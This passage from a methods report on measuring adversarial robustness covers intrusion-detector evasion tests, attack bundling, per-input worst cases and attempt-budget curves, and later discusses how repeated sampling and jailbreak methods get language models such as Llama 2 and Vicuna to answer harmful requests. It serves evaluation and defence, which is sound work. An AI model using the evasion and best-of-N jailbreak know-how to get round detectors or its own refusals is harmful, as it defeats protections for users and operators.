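The size of the effect is less certain than its shape. In another experiment in the same study, the inflation from the best of ten seeds was 0.045, almost three times the 0.016 in the table. The effect also depends heavily on the amount of data. In a further experiment, the inflation was 0.059 with 2,000 rows and only 0.007 with 5,000, although part of that drop may come from a change of datasets, since only the larger datasets have 5,000 rows.

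Selecting the best of many results can produce an apparent success even when no real success is possible. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine a contest to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 90% right. Among 1,000 independent entrants, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. The winner's expected accuracy on new flips would still be 50%.

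They also simulated more realistic contests, in which every classifier has a true accuracy of 90% and the test set has 3,000 cases. The best of 100 classifiers scored 91.35% on average, close to the 91.37% given by the normal formula. The best of 1,000 scored 91.73%. When the simulated classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, that figure fell to 91.40%, because their scores differed less from one another and picking the highest therefore raised the result less.

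Shared noise made a larger difference in a real case. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, re-examined their own AutoML system, a program that tries many models on a dataset and keeps the best. It had appeared to beat two established systems, partly because it scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score. After they corrected the comparison, it won on 34.3% of datasets, down from 59.4%. Selection on the test data accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of this drop, and most of the rest came from unequal computing time.

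Zhang and Zhao had estimated that selection could inflate accuracy by up to 1.30 points, but they measured only 0.27. Their estimate replaced c(K) with √(2 ln K), which is too high (2.45 instead of 1.87 for K = 20). They also compared the highest score with that of an already well-chosen model, which made the measured bias smaller. The main reason they give for the gap is that they scored all the candidates on the same test rows. An unusually easy set of rows raises every score together without changing the best one's lead.

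The same applies to perturbation iterations, since each one alters the same packets. If the test set contains many packets that are easy to disguise, all twenty scores fall together and the gap between average and worst does not grow. The Var($p_i$) term in the formula describes this effect. A tester who assumes full binomial noise may overestimate the inflation several times over, as Zhang and Zhao did. The smaller inflation weakens the practical case for reporting the average, though the bias is still in the same direction.

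Bajgar and colleagues make the more general argument against single extreme results. They trained two kinds of neural network many times with fixed settings. The middle half of the accuracies covered a range of 0.98 points for one network and 1.20 for the other. Successive published results on the same two tasks typically differed by 0.86 and 1.15 points, so a lucky run could pass for an advance. Their objections carry over to the worst iteration with little change:

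- One extreme run is a poor guide to what someone repeating the experiment will get.
- The expected extreme depends on the number of runs, which papers often leave out, so results from different teams are not comparable.
- A "best possible" or "worst possible" score has no clear meaning for a random process unless the number of tries is fixed.
- A claim that some run once reached a certain score is almost impossible to refute, because no number of ordinary results contradicts it.

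The second objection is the most damaging for adversarial tests and the easiest to fix, since the tester only has to state K. The last objection is weaker here, because a tester who saves the altered packets can let others rerun them, and a deterministic classifier will give the same score. However, the rerun confirms the result only for that set of packets.

### Reporting the spread and re-scoring the worst iteration

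The simplest remedy is to report the average, the standard deviation across iterations, and K. A reader can then estimate how low the worst score should be. Publishing all the scores is better still, and twenty scores fit on one line. Bajgar and colleagues recommend this where possible. Reporting n as well lets a reader compare the observed spread with the binomial limit.

The full list would also help a reader notice an iteration that really is different. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an integral for the expected value of a draw at any rank. With twenty normally distributed scores, the second-lowest should be about 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest about half a standard deviation below that. A score several standard deviations away from the others would deserve an explanation. It might come from a software error or from a set of alterations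 that exposed a real weakness, and a reader who saw only the average would miss it.

A tester who suspects a real weakness should re-score the iteration on newly altered packets, because the classifier would give the original ones the same labels again. The tester has to identify what supposedly made the iteration special, such as a cluster of packet lengths, and generate new alterations with that property. If the score stays low, the weakness is real, but if it returns to the average, the first result was luck.

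Bajgar and colleagues provide a formula for how much of a selected run's lead should survive a second test. Let ρ be the correlation between a run's scores on the two tests. For the lowest score, their result becomes

$$E[\text{score on re-test}] = \mu - \rho \, c(K)\, s$$

with μ and s now describing scores on the second test. If nothing carries over from one test to the next, ρ is zero and the expected score is simply the average. In their experiments with fixed settings, where runs differed only by chance, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.18, so a selected run would keep less than a fifth of its lead. When the settings also varied, the correlation for one of the networks rose to 0.83. Runs with different settings differ in lasting ways, and selecting among them finds something real.

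The two studies by Anthi's group differ in this respect. The twenty smart-home iterations are repeats of one attack, so the worst of them should look much like the others when re-scored. In the industrial control study, each score came from a different setting of the attack, and a damaging setting may well remain damaging on new data, so the case for the average is much weaker. The tester should still choose the worst setting on one set of inputs and report its effect on another, because part of the difference between it and the other settings is probably luck, even when most of it is real.

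### The objection that an attacker does not draw at random

The main objection to reporting the average is that it describes the effect of random alterations, whereas an attacker can choose which alterations to use. They can try several versions of a packet and keep the ones that get past the detector. For a defender facing such an attacker, the average is too optimistic, however precisely the tester measures it.

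The reply is right about that attacker. Bajgar and colleagues accept a similar exception for an engineer who will train several models and deploy the best. The expected best of that many models is then more informative than the mean, and they suggest estimating it by running more experiments than that and using all the results. A tester could estimate the expected worst of five iterations from twenty in the same way. The result would then reflect what someone can do, and extra runs would make the estimate more precise without pushing it towards the extreme.

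But the reply gives little support for reporting the worst iteration. That figure describes an attacker who prepares twenty sets of 16,495 altered packets, finds out how well each set would work, and sends the best one. In the smart-home study, this would have gained the attacker at most half a point of weighted F1. An attacker who can find out which packets succeed has no reason to choose among whole sets, because they could choose a version of each packet separately.

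## The case for reporting the worst case

Attackers can choose whichever alterations work, so security researchers judge a defence by the most damaging attack that its threat model allows. They also argue that a test can miss attacks that would work. If an altered packet gets past a detector, the tester knows that the packet can evade it, but if the detector catches the packet, a different alteration might still have worked. The evasion rate in any test is therefore a lower bound on the share of packets that could evade the detector, and the measured robustness score is an upper bound on its true robustness.

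Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives the example of a classifier with an error rate of 3% under one attack, 11% under a second and 99% under a third. All three figures are lower bounds on the classifier's worst-case error rate, so the highest is the closest to it. The average, 38%, is a worse estimate than 99%, and a tester could lower it further by adding attacks that do not work.

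The worst of twenty average scores suffers from selection bias, because a lucky pass is weak evidence about the next one. But if the question is whether some permitted alteration fools the classifier, one success is enough to answer it, even if it was found by luck. Against a deterministic classifier, an attacker can reuse the successful version. For the packets in the test, more tries bring the measured evasion rate closer to the true rate without exceeding it.

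Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of telling them apart. An adversary who searches for the failure has a better chance, so Carlini and colleagues recommend worst-case tests even for systems that face random disturbances but no attacker.

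A weak attack can make a fragile classifier look almost immune. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) meashures the accuracy of XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, averaged over a range of attack strengths. On phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.980 under the ZOO attack and 0.362 under Square Attack. ZOO changes each feature slightly to see how the output changes, but most small changes have no effect on the output of decision trees, so ZOO ends up searching almost at random. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. Only the lower score shows how vulnerable the classifier is, and averaging the two would raise it to 0.67.

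### Attack bundling

Papers that test a defence often list its error rate under each attack. Goodfellow calls this a "many attack table" and warns that a long list of failed attacks can make a defence look strong even when another attack in the table breaks it. He accepts the format for diagnosis. For example, it can show that a model resists attacks that follow its gradients but not attacks built on a different model, a sign that its gradients are misleading. The format also suits studies of the attacks themselves. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares five attacks by their success rates and by how inconspicuous their alterations are.

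A "worst attack table" adds a column with the highest error rate, 99% in Goodfellow's example. This is the error rate against an attacker who tries several attacks, picks the one with the best overall result and uses it on every input. Goodfellow considers the table an improvement but thinks it still overstates the defence's strength, because a real attacker can choose a different attack for each input.

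"Attack bundling" allows for that. The tester runs every attack on every input, takes the worst outcome for each input, and only then averages. Goodfellow's smallest illustration has two inputs and two attacks, with 1 for an error by the classifier:

| Input | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Error rate** | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The maximum over attacks is 50%, yet an attacker who matches the attack to the input succeeds every time.

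Larger examples can make the gap almost as wide as possible. Take n inputs and n attacks, and suppose that attack i fools the classifier on input i and on no other. Every attack then has an error rate of 1/n, and so does the worst of them. But each input falls to one of the attacks, so the bundled error rate is 1. The maximum over attacks understates the error rate by

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

which is 50 percentage points for two attacks, 95 for twenty and 99 for a hundred.

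Bundling still gives only a lower bound on the error rate, but a tighter one than the maximum over attacks. The maximum is exact if a single attack finds an error on every input where one exists, while bundling is exact if, for each of those inputs, at least one attack in the bundle finds an error.

Goodfellow points out that n random restarts of one attack amount to a bundle of n attacks. The same is true of n perturbation iterations. The worst of twenty iterations corresponds to the maximum column of a worst-attack table, and the worst case for each input corresponds to the bundled result.

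Carlini and colleagues, whose co-authors include Goodfellow, put the same rule in their checklist for testing defences. If f(a(x)) is 1 when the classifier labels input x correctly after attack a, and 0 when it does not, the tester should report

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a}\; f(a(x))$$

The per-input figure takes the minimum over attacks for each input, then the mean over inputs. A worst-attack table takes the mean over inputs first and then the minimum over attacks, so its score is always the same or higher. Supporters of the per-input figure also like it because it settles arguments in which one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y.

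They concede that the worst single attack often comes very close to the per-input result. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests a bundle of two attacks, called CAA, on five kinds of neural network and four datasets. CAA first runs a fast gradient method, then applies a slower evolutionary search to the inputs the first method failed to fool. In 17 of the 20 pairings of network and dataset, accuracy under the bundle was less than 3 points lower than under the stronger attack alone. In the other three, the difference was 4.9, 6.5 and 6.8 points. The largest difference was for a network that detects phishing addresses, which had an accuracy of 56.3% under one attack, 56.5% under the other and 49.5% under both. The two attacks had nearly equal scores but fooled partly different inputs, as in Goodfellow's table.

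The concession is reasonable for attacks like these, which search hard for an error on every input. A strong attack finds most of the errors that any attack would find, so the others add few. The concession does not apply to random perturbation iterations, which are all equally weak and do not search for errors.

### One flag in the smart-home study

In one case from the smart-home study, the difference is very large. When only the "do not fragment" flag was random, J48 missed 8,250 of the 16,495 attack packets, almost exactly half.

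If one value of the flag causes the misses, an attacker has no reason to choose at random and can use that value on every packet. J48 then misses all of them, and its weighted F1 falls to the floor of 33.3%.

The published counts strongly support this reading. J48 caught all 16,495 packets before the attack. A random draw leaves the flag unchanged in about half of them, and J48 catches those again because they are identical to the originals. All 8,250 misses must come from packets whose flag changed. A fair draw would have changed only about 8,250 packets, so J48 must have missed at least about 98% of them. Anthi and colleagues also report that most benign packets had the flag set and few attack packets did, so the change that caused a miss was nearly always from 0 to 1.

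The same reasoning applies to the other classifiers, which also caught almost all of the original packets. The share of attack packets they missed under the random flag is one minus their published recall. Doubling that share gives the miss rate when every packet carries the damaging value.

| Classifier | Missed, random flag | Missed, damaging value | Weighted F1, random flag | Weighted F1, damaging value |
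|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48 | 50% | 100% | 73.3 | 33 |
| SVM | 50% | 100% | 73.4 | 33 |
| Random forest | 17% | 34% | 91.5 | 83 |
| Bayesian network | 1% | 2% | 99.5 | 99 |

The calculation assumes that the researchers drew each packet's flag independently, with every value equally likely, and that the same value causes the damage in every packet. If the damaging value differed between packets, the last column would still be correct for an attacker who chose the value separately for each packet.

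The worst of twenty random iterations would not show any of this. By chance alone, it should be about 0.4 points below the average for J48 and the SVM, 0.2 points for the random forest and less than 0.1 for the Bayesian network. J48's worst iteration would score about 72.9%, which is 40 points above the score an attacker could force. A random iteration would fall to that lower score only if the coin flip for every one of the 16,495 packets came out the damaging way.

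The per-input worst case would reveal the weakness in the same twenty iterations. A packet has about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing the harmless value twenty times in a row, so almost certainly every packet would have carried the damaging value at least once. The researchers probably had the data to detect the weakness, but neither the average nor the worst iteration could show it.

So the worst iteration slightly overstates the average robustness loss and can greatly understate the loss in the per-input worst case. J48 loses 66.6 points when one flag is set deliberately. The study's headline loss of 47.2 points came from altering seven features at random, including this flag. The SVM would also lose 66.6 points, compared with 32.2 in the seven-feature attack. For the random forest and the Bayesian network, the random seven-feature attack does more damage than the flag alone. The per-input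 worst case of the seven-feature attack is unknown for both, but based on the published scores it could be anywhere from 33.3% up to the worst iteration, which was 79.5% for the random forest and 89.0% for the Bayesian network.

An attacker would not need access to the detector to find the damaging value, because anyone imitating the home's ordinary traffic would copy the flag from that traffic.

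J48's result for the time to live may have a similar explanation. J48 caught every packet at the original settings but missed 58.2% when the researchers drew the value from 30 to 70. If 24 of the 41 whole numbers in that range always fooled J48 and the other 17 never did, the expected miss rate would be 58.5%. The counts cannot prove this, since the values that fool J48 might differ from packet to packet, but a tester could check by trying all 41 values on each packet.

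### Taking the worst case of an F1-score

Accuracy is an average over inputs, so its per-input worst case is easy to define. The worst case for F1 is less obvious because F1 depends on totals for the whole test set, and the worst outcome for one packet might in principle depend on what happened to the others.

With two classes, it does not. Let N be the number of malicious packets, M the number of benign packets and TN the benign packets labelled correctly, with TP, FP and FN as before. Then

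$$F_{\text{malicious}} = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + N + FP}, \qquad F_{\text{benign}} = \frac{2\,TN}{TN + M + FN}$$

When the detector misses one more malicious packet, TP falls by one, FN rises by one and everything else stays the same. The F1 scores for both classes fall, whatever happened to the other packets. Weighted F1 is therefore lowest when the detector misses every packet it can be made to miss. The tester can count these packets and calculate F1 once from the totals.

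This rule can fail with three or more classes, because an altered packet could then receive any of several wrong labels, and the damage from each depends on how many other packets have the same label. The tester would have to say which wrong labels the attacker wants, or use a measure such as the share of malicious packets labelled benign.

### Recent tests on tabular data

Bundled attacks are also used on tabular data, where each input is a row of features. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used the bundled attack CAA on a range of models, including random forests. They attacked only the positive class, so their accuracy under attack is recall. The random forest's recall fell from 95.9% to 48.3% on phishing addresses, from 64.6% to 27.5% on credit applications and from 49.3% to 11.0% on intensive-care records. CAA's gradient stage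 does not work on trees, so the evolutionary search must have caused the whole drop.

They ran the attack five times with different random seeds and reported the average, along with a spread of 0.4 to 1.6 points for the random forest. Their method takes the worst case over the attempts within each run, then averages over the runs, which gives a stable measure of a strong attack. A strict follower of Goodfellow would also bundle the five runs, since an attacker could also repeat the attack. Bundling might lower the scores noticeably if different runs fooled different inputs, which is possible even though the spread between runs is small.

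In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study a family of classifiers that includes support vector machines. They define robust accuracy by the worst case for each input, so an input counts as an error if any change within the allowed limit makes the classifier get it wrong. They search for such changes with gradient attacks and use a gradient-free attack to check that the gradients are not misleading. No search can cover every possible change, so their measured scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

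Other testers publish both an average and a worst case. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that gives a classifier two robustness scores out of 100. The "standard" score averages over all the attacks, and the "worst-case" score uses the most effective attack for each of the attacker's objectives. An intrusion detector built with CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, had a standard score of 65, which AURORA's scale labels "robust", and a worst-case score of 13, which it labels "not robust".

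The standard score is high largely because some of the attacks were ineffective. One attack changed 89.2% of the detector's labels, while ZOO changed none. Leaving out ZOO would lower the standard score even though the detector stayed the same. The score of 13 avoids this problem, but it comes from a table of results for the most damaging single attack. AURORA does not combine the attacks input by input, and a score that did could be lower still.

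### Whether the altered packets still work

All of this assumes that the altered packets are real attacks. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, warn that "a successful adversarial attack is not necessarily a successful cyber-attack". Their example uses two features of a traffic flow, the shortest and the longest gap between packets. Making the shortest gap longer than the longest might fool a classifier, but no network could carry such traffic. Other alterations produce traffic that is possible but harmless. A flood with long pauses between packets might be classified as benign, correctly, because it no longer overloads anything.

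Invalid inputs distort the worst case much more than the average. Suppose 5% of random alterations produce an impossible packet, and impossible packets always fool the detector. They can raise the average evasion rate by at most 5 points. Over twenty iterations, however, 64% of the packets would be made impossible at least once, and all of those would count as evasions in the per-input worst case.

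Silva and colleagues show how large the effect can be. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of their detector's labels when they let it alter features freely. It did so by writing values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. When they restricted the attack to changes that fit the data's format, it changed 42.9% of the labels.

Discounting invalid samples afterwards can cause the opposite error. AURORA reduces the weight of unrealistic alterations, which cut the unrestricted attack's result from 81.8% to 0.12%. With only unrestricted attacks in the test, the detector's worst-case score rose from 13 to 73. The score rose because the attacks had produced impossible inputs, not because the detector had become safer, and Silva and colleagues warn that a user could mistake such a score for robustness.

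The remedy is to restrict the attacker to valid alterations and look for the worst case among them. Simonetto and colleagues build rules into their attack that specify, for example, which features the attacker cannot change and how features must relate to one another. If an altered input still breaks a rule, they count it as correctly classified rather than as a successful attack. *CaFA* (2025) describes an attack that learns such rules from the data and adjusts its altered inputs to satisfy them.

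Vitorino and colleagues learned which values and combinations were permitted for each type of cyber-attack. They then altered each malicious flow until the classifier mislabelled it or they had made 30 attempts. This comes close to finding the worst case for each flow among valid alterations. Requiring realistic inputs makes the worst case more credible, and even with this requirement, one tree-based classifier's accuracy on malicious traffic fell to 26%.

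The smart-home study meets some of these requirements, since it used valid ranges, packets that stand alone and features that ordinary packet-crafting software can set. But Anthi and colleagues altered records in a dataset, and they describe no test of whether the altered packets could still overwhelm a device. Some combinations look doubtful, such as setting both "do not fragment" and "more fragments follow", which independent draws would do on about a quarter of the packets in the seven-feature attack. An attacker can send such a packet, but it may not do what the original did. A per-input worst case for that attack would require checking every combination it relied on.

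An attack that changes only the "do not fragment" flag is much more plausible. The flag affects a packet only when a router would otherwise need to split it, and the attack packet in the paper's worked example was just 94 bytes long. An attacker could very probably set the flag on every packet without weakening the flood, so the fall to 33% for J48 and the SVM is a realistic threat.

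## The case for reporting results by the attacker's number of attempts

The iteration average measures results against an attacker who gets one try at each packet, and the per-input worst case over twenty iterations measures them against an attacker who gets twenty. Both are points on a curve that plots results against the number of attempts, from one to twenty. On this third view, testers should publish the whole curve and let readers pick the point that fits their threat model.

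The threat model also has to let the attacker choose among the tries. Twenty tries help little if the attacker can send only one and cannot tell which of them worked. The worst iteration is not a point on the curve, because it comes from choosing among whole passes rather than among versions of a single packet.

### From one attempt to many

Let p be the chance that one attempt on an input succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent. (In the discussion of averages, $p_i$ was the defender's chance of catching a packet. Here p is the attacker's chance of success.) One attempt fails with probability 1−p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1−p) to the power K, so

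$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. It has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. With 10 attempts the chance would be 9.6%, and with 392 it would be 98%. A published success rate of 60% could therefore come from an attack that usually works or from one that almost never works but was tried many times.

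### Inputs that are not equally vulnerable

The formula applies to one input. Across a test set p usually varies, and two systems with the same average p can then have very different curves. In each row of this table, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time on average:

| How the 2% is spread over the inputs | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input has a 2% chance | 2% | 18% | 87% |
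| Half have a 4% chance, half have none | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| 2% always fall, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Extra attempts on an input that has already fallen are wasted, and so are extra attempts on one that cannot fall. For a given average, the attacker therefore gains most from repetition when all inputs are equally vulnerable. (In mathematical terms, 1−(1−p)^K is a concave function of p, so spreading out p lowers its average.)

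*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to model how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies across inputs. Under this model, the share of inputs on which all N attempts fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N to the power −α, where α is one of the distribution's two parameters. If α is 0.2, making ten times as many attempts reduces this share to about 63% of its previous value. If every input had the same p, the share would fall exponentially with N.

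How much a wide spread protects depends on what the attacker wants. The same paper considers an attacker who draws a new input for each attempt. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then 1−(1−θ)^N, where θ is the average p, so the spread makes no difference. This applies to an attacker who would accept any victim, while one who needs a particular victim may find that victim hard to attack.

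In the smart-home study, about 21% of altered packets got past the Bayesian network under the seven-feature attack. If every packet had a 21% chance on each try, 51% would get through within three tries and 99% within twenty. The figure would stay at 21% if the same packets got through each time.

### Estimating the curve from recorded attempts

A tester who has recorded every attempt does not need to assume anything about the spread. Suppose there are K recorded attempts on input i and $c_i$ of them succeeded. For a budget of k attempts, with k no larger than K, the tester asks how often a random selection of k recorded attempts would include a success. There are $\binom{K}{k}$ possible selections, and $\binom{K-c_i}{k}$ of them contain only failures. Averaging over the n inputs gives

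$$\hat{A}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\frac{\binom{K-c_i}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}\right]$$

where a selection of k failures counts as impossible if there are fewer than k failures on record. With k = 1 this is the iteration average, and with k = K it is the per-input worst case.

The estimator is unbiased if attempts are independent. Any particular k attempts on an input all fail with probability (1−p)^k, and the ratio in the formula is the fraction of all selections of k attempts in which every attempt fails. Putting the observed rate $c_i/K$ into the earlier formula is simpler but gives an estimate that is too low on average. With one success in twenty attempts and a budget of ten, the simpler method gives 40%, while the selection formula gives 50%.

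In the five-packet example from the start of the report, the three iterations give an evasion rate of 46.7% for one attempt, 80% for two and 100% for three. In the alternative arrangement, where the same packets tended to evade each time, the rates are 46.7%, 53.3% and 60%. Two attempts are enough to distinguish the two arrangements.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this calculation for attacks on language models and adds a second measure, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. If an input has c successes among K recorded attempts, and the attempts are taken in random order, this number is (K+1)/(c+1), or 10.5 for one success in twenty. The paper reports the median over inputs with at least one success. This excludes the most resistant inputs, those with no successes, so a reader also needs to know how many there were.

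The calculation is exact for any set of recorded attempts, but it describes a real attacker only if those attempts were genuinely different. In one experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*, the hundred attempts per request used identical text and a model set to answer deterministically, so they differed only through small irregularities in how the computer grouped its work. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts.

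The estimator cannot extrapolate beyond K without a model of the spread. If a packet survives twenty iterations, we cannot tell from them whether it would survive a thousand. The expected-minimum formula for whole iterations does not help either, because it describes noise in a total, not what happens to individual packets.

### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse. The paper treats a published success rate as an estimate of a quantity in the world, called the estimand, that depends on the threat model. Two rates are worth comparing only if their estimands are comparable and each rate measures its estimand well. The paper gives the example of a medical trial that compares three-year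 survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

The term "attack success rate" is misleading because it usually refers to the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A researcher can raise it by allowing more attempts per goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison in an earlier study of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for one method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for another, GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. For GCG, they generated a single final response. A method with only a 1% chance of success per response would succeed on 98% of requests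 under the 392-response procedure. The published rates therefore don't show which method is more effective, though GCG might still be worse with an equal number of attempts.

Their follow-up experiment produced a real example of equal averages with different curves. They took 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a language model's output is). But the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests, but on others they raised the chance from almost zero to a small one, which became large over 49 attempts.

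Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreak methods work better than sending the same request repeatedly. An earlier comparison had allowed 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but had tried each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova's team sent each unmodified request to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response that counted as a success. In the earlier comparison, the best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most had scored below 60%. The teams used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but much of the elaborate methods' apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts. An attack should therefore be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of attempts.

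These numbers are also weak because many of the 160 requests were not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues point to one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Allowing the same number of attempts makes two measures comparable, but a harmless answer is still not a security failure.

Nguyen and colleagues provide a more dramatic example. They tested two jailbreak methods, called rewriting and DeepInception, on 50 requests to a model named Vicuna:

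| | Rewriting | DeepInception | Rewriting's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) | 32% (one response) | 32 points |
| Revised budgets | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) | 66% (five responses) | −50 points |

The whole 82-point swing cannot be attributed to the number of attempts alone. For rewriting, the number of responses and the number of separate searches changed together. Each round of a search builds on the one before, so five searches explore more widely than one, and Nguyen and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two effects. Equal numbers of responses can also require different amounts of computation. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment, and each of the 50 requests accounts for two points.

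The change in DeepInception's success rate is easier to interpret because only the number of responses changed, from one to five. If each response had a 32% chance of success regardless of the request, five responses would have produced a success rate of 85%. The observed 66% suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

### Who can choose among the attempts

A budget of twenty attempts means little unless the tester specifies how the attacker learns which one worked. Goodfellow discusses several possibilities, partly to explain the limits of his own proposal, attack bundling.

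An attacker with a copy of the classifier is in the strongest position, because they can test any number of alterations in private and send only the ones that work. The defender sees one attempt per packet and cannot limit the private ones by blocking accounts or counting failures. Computing time limits the number of attempts, so the relevant results are at the right-hand end of the curve, where that number is largest. Time can still be short, as it can be for an attacker Goodfellow mentions who has a perfect copy but does not know in advance which input they will have to alter.

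An attacker without a copy may still send inputs and observe the outcome. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) models an attacker who learns only whether the detector labels each probe legitimate or malicious. This feedback is enough to choose the best version of each packet, but the defender now receives every probe. Goodfellow notes that a service might ban an account that seems to be trying out attacks.

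A small calculation shows how much such a ban can matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker banned with probability d. The attacker continues only after a failure that goes unnoticed, so the chance S of eventual success satisfies S = p + (1−p)(1−d)S, which gives

$$S = \frac{p}{p + d(1-p)}$$

With p at 1% and d at 5%, the attacker succeeds at most 17% of the time, however large the budget. With no risk of a ban, enough attempts would make success almost certain. The calculation assumes that a banned attacker cannot return under another name.

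Real intrusion detectors may reveal less than a label for each packet. A detector that only alerts an administrator sends nothing back to the attacker. One that blocks traffic may reveal something indirectly, because an attacker flooding a camera can see whether the camera stops responding. This shows how the whole flood performed, but not which of its 16,495 packets got through. With only this feedback, an attacker could choose among whole passes, as the worst iteration assumes, but would learn far more by sending one flood with the "do not fragment" flag set and another with it unset.

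An attacker who gets no feedback must commit to one version of each packet. If they alter packets at random, the iteration average is the right summary. But they may be able to do better by choosing the version that fools the most substitute models, as Goodfellow suggests, and hoping that it also fools the real one. For a defender facing this attacker, the iteration average is too optimistic and the per-input worst case is too pessimistic.

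An attacker does not need feedback if failures have no consequences and one success is enough. A blind attacker who needs a single malicious packet to arrive can send twenty versions of it without learning which one worked. A flood, however, requires volume. Sending twenty versions of every packet makes the flood twenty times as large, but the share that gets through is still the average. The per-input worst case in the smart-home study therefore applies only to an attacker who can test packets before the flood begins.

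### Classifiers with random outputs

Unlike the four Weka classifiers, some classifiers can give the same input different labels, and some researchers have added randomness as a defence. An attacker can then succeed by submitting the same input repeatedly.

A deterministic classifier gives the same input the same label every time, but a random one may mislabel it if the attacker keeps resubmitting it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". If a random classifier labels an input correctly with probability q, it does so N times in a row with probability q^N. At q = 0.99 and N = 100, that is 37%, so an attacker who submits the input 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one error.

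They tested the argument on randomized smoothing, a defence for image classifiers that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the predictions. They computed 100,000 noisy predictions for each test image, grouped them into votes, and calculated how often an image would be classified correctly every time it was submitted. Accuracy fell as the number of submissions grew, even with the 100 noisy copies per vote that the defence's inventors used. It did not decline in a version that reused the same noise every time.

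Fixing the noise can reduce accuracy under attack. For DiffPure, a different defence, accuracy under a strong attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and using three matched the result with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that randomness contributes little to the robustness, which seems fair for three patterns but less so for one.

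Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, takes the opposite view, having found that adding randomness to a random forest in both training and use made it more robust on intrusion and spam data. The two findings may be compatible, because randomness can make a detector harder to study while also giving a persistent attacker more chances to evade it. Which effect is larger depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

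Language models are also random classifiers of a kind, since they may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response each, none succeeded. With 100 responses each, half of the requests had at least one success according to an automatic judge that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. A cruder judge, which only checked for refusal phrases, counted a success for all 50. Manual inspection found a success for about 42%.

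Part of that gap comes from the judge's mistakes, which add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successes, and its errors are independent, it will record at least one false success for 63% of requests after 100 harmless responses to each. Invalid packets distort the per-input worst case in the same way. A test that allows many attempts therefore needs a more accurate judge than a single-attempt test, and a control in which the tester repeats the unaltered inputs the same number of times.

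Randomness also weakens the assumption that an attacker can reuse an alteration that has worked. Suppose every altered version of a packet has a 10% chance of evading a random detector. An attacker who tries twenty versions on their own copy of the detector has an 88% chance of finding one that works, but that version still has only a 10% chance against the real detector. The per-input worst case of 88% is correct if a success during the search already does the damage, but far too high if the attacker has to repeat it. Goodfellow's solution is to choose the alteration that works best on average over several runs. The tester should then score that alteration on fresh runs, for the same reason that a suspiciously bad iteration needs a second test.

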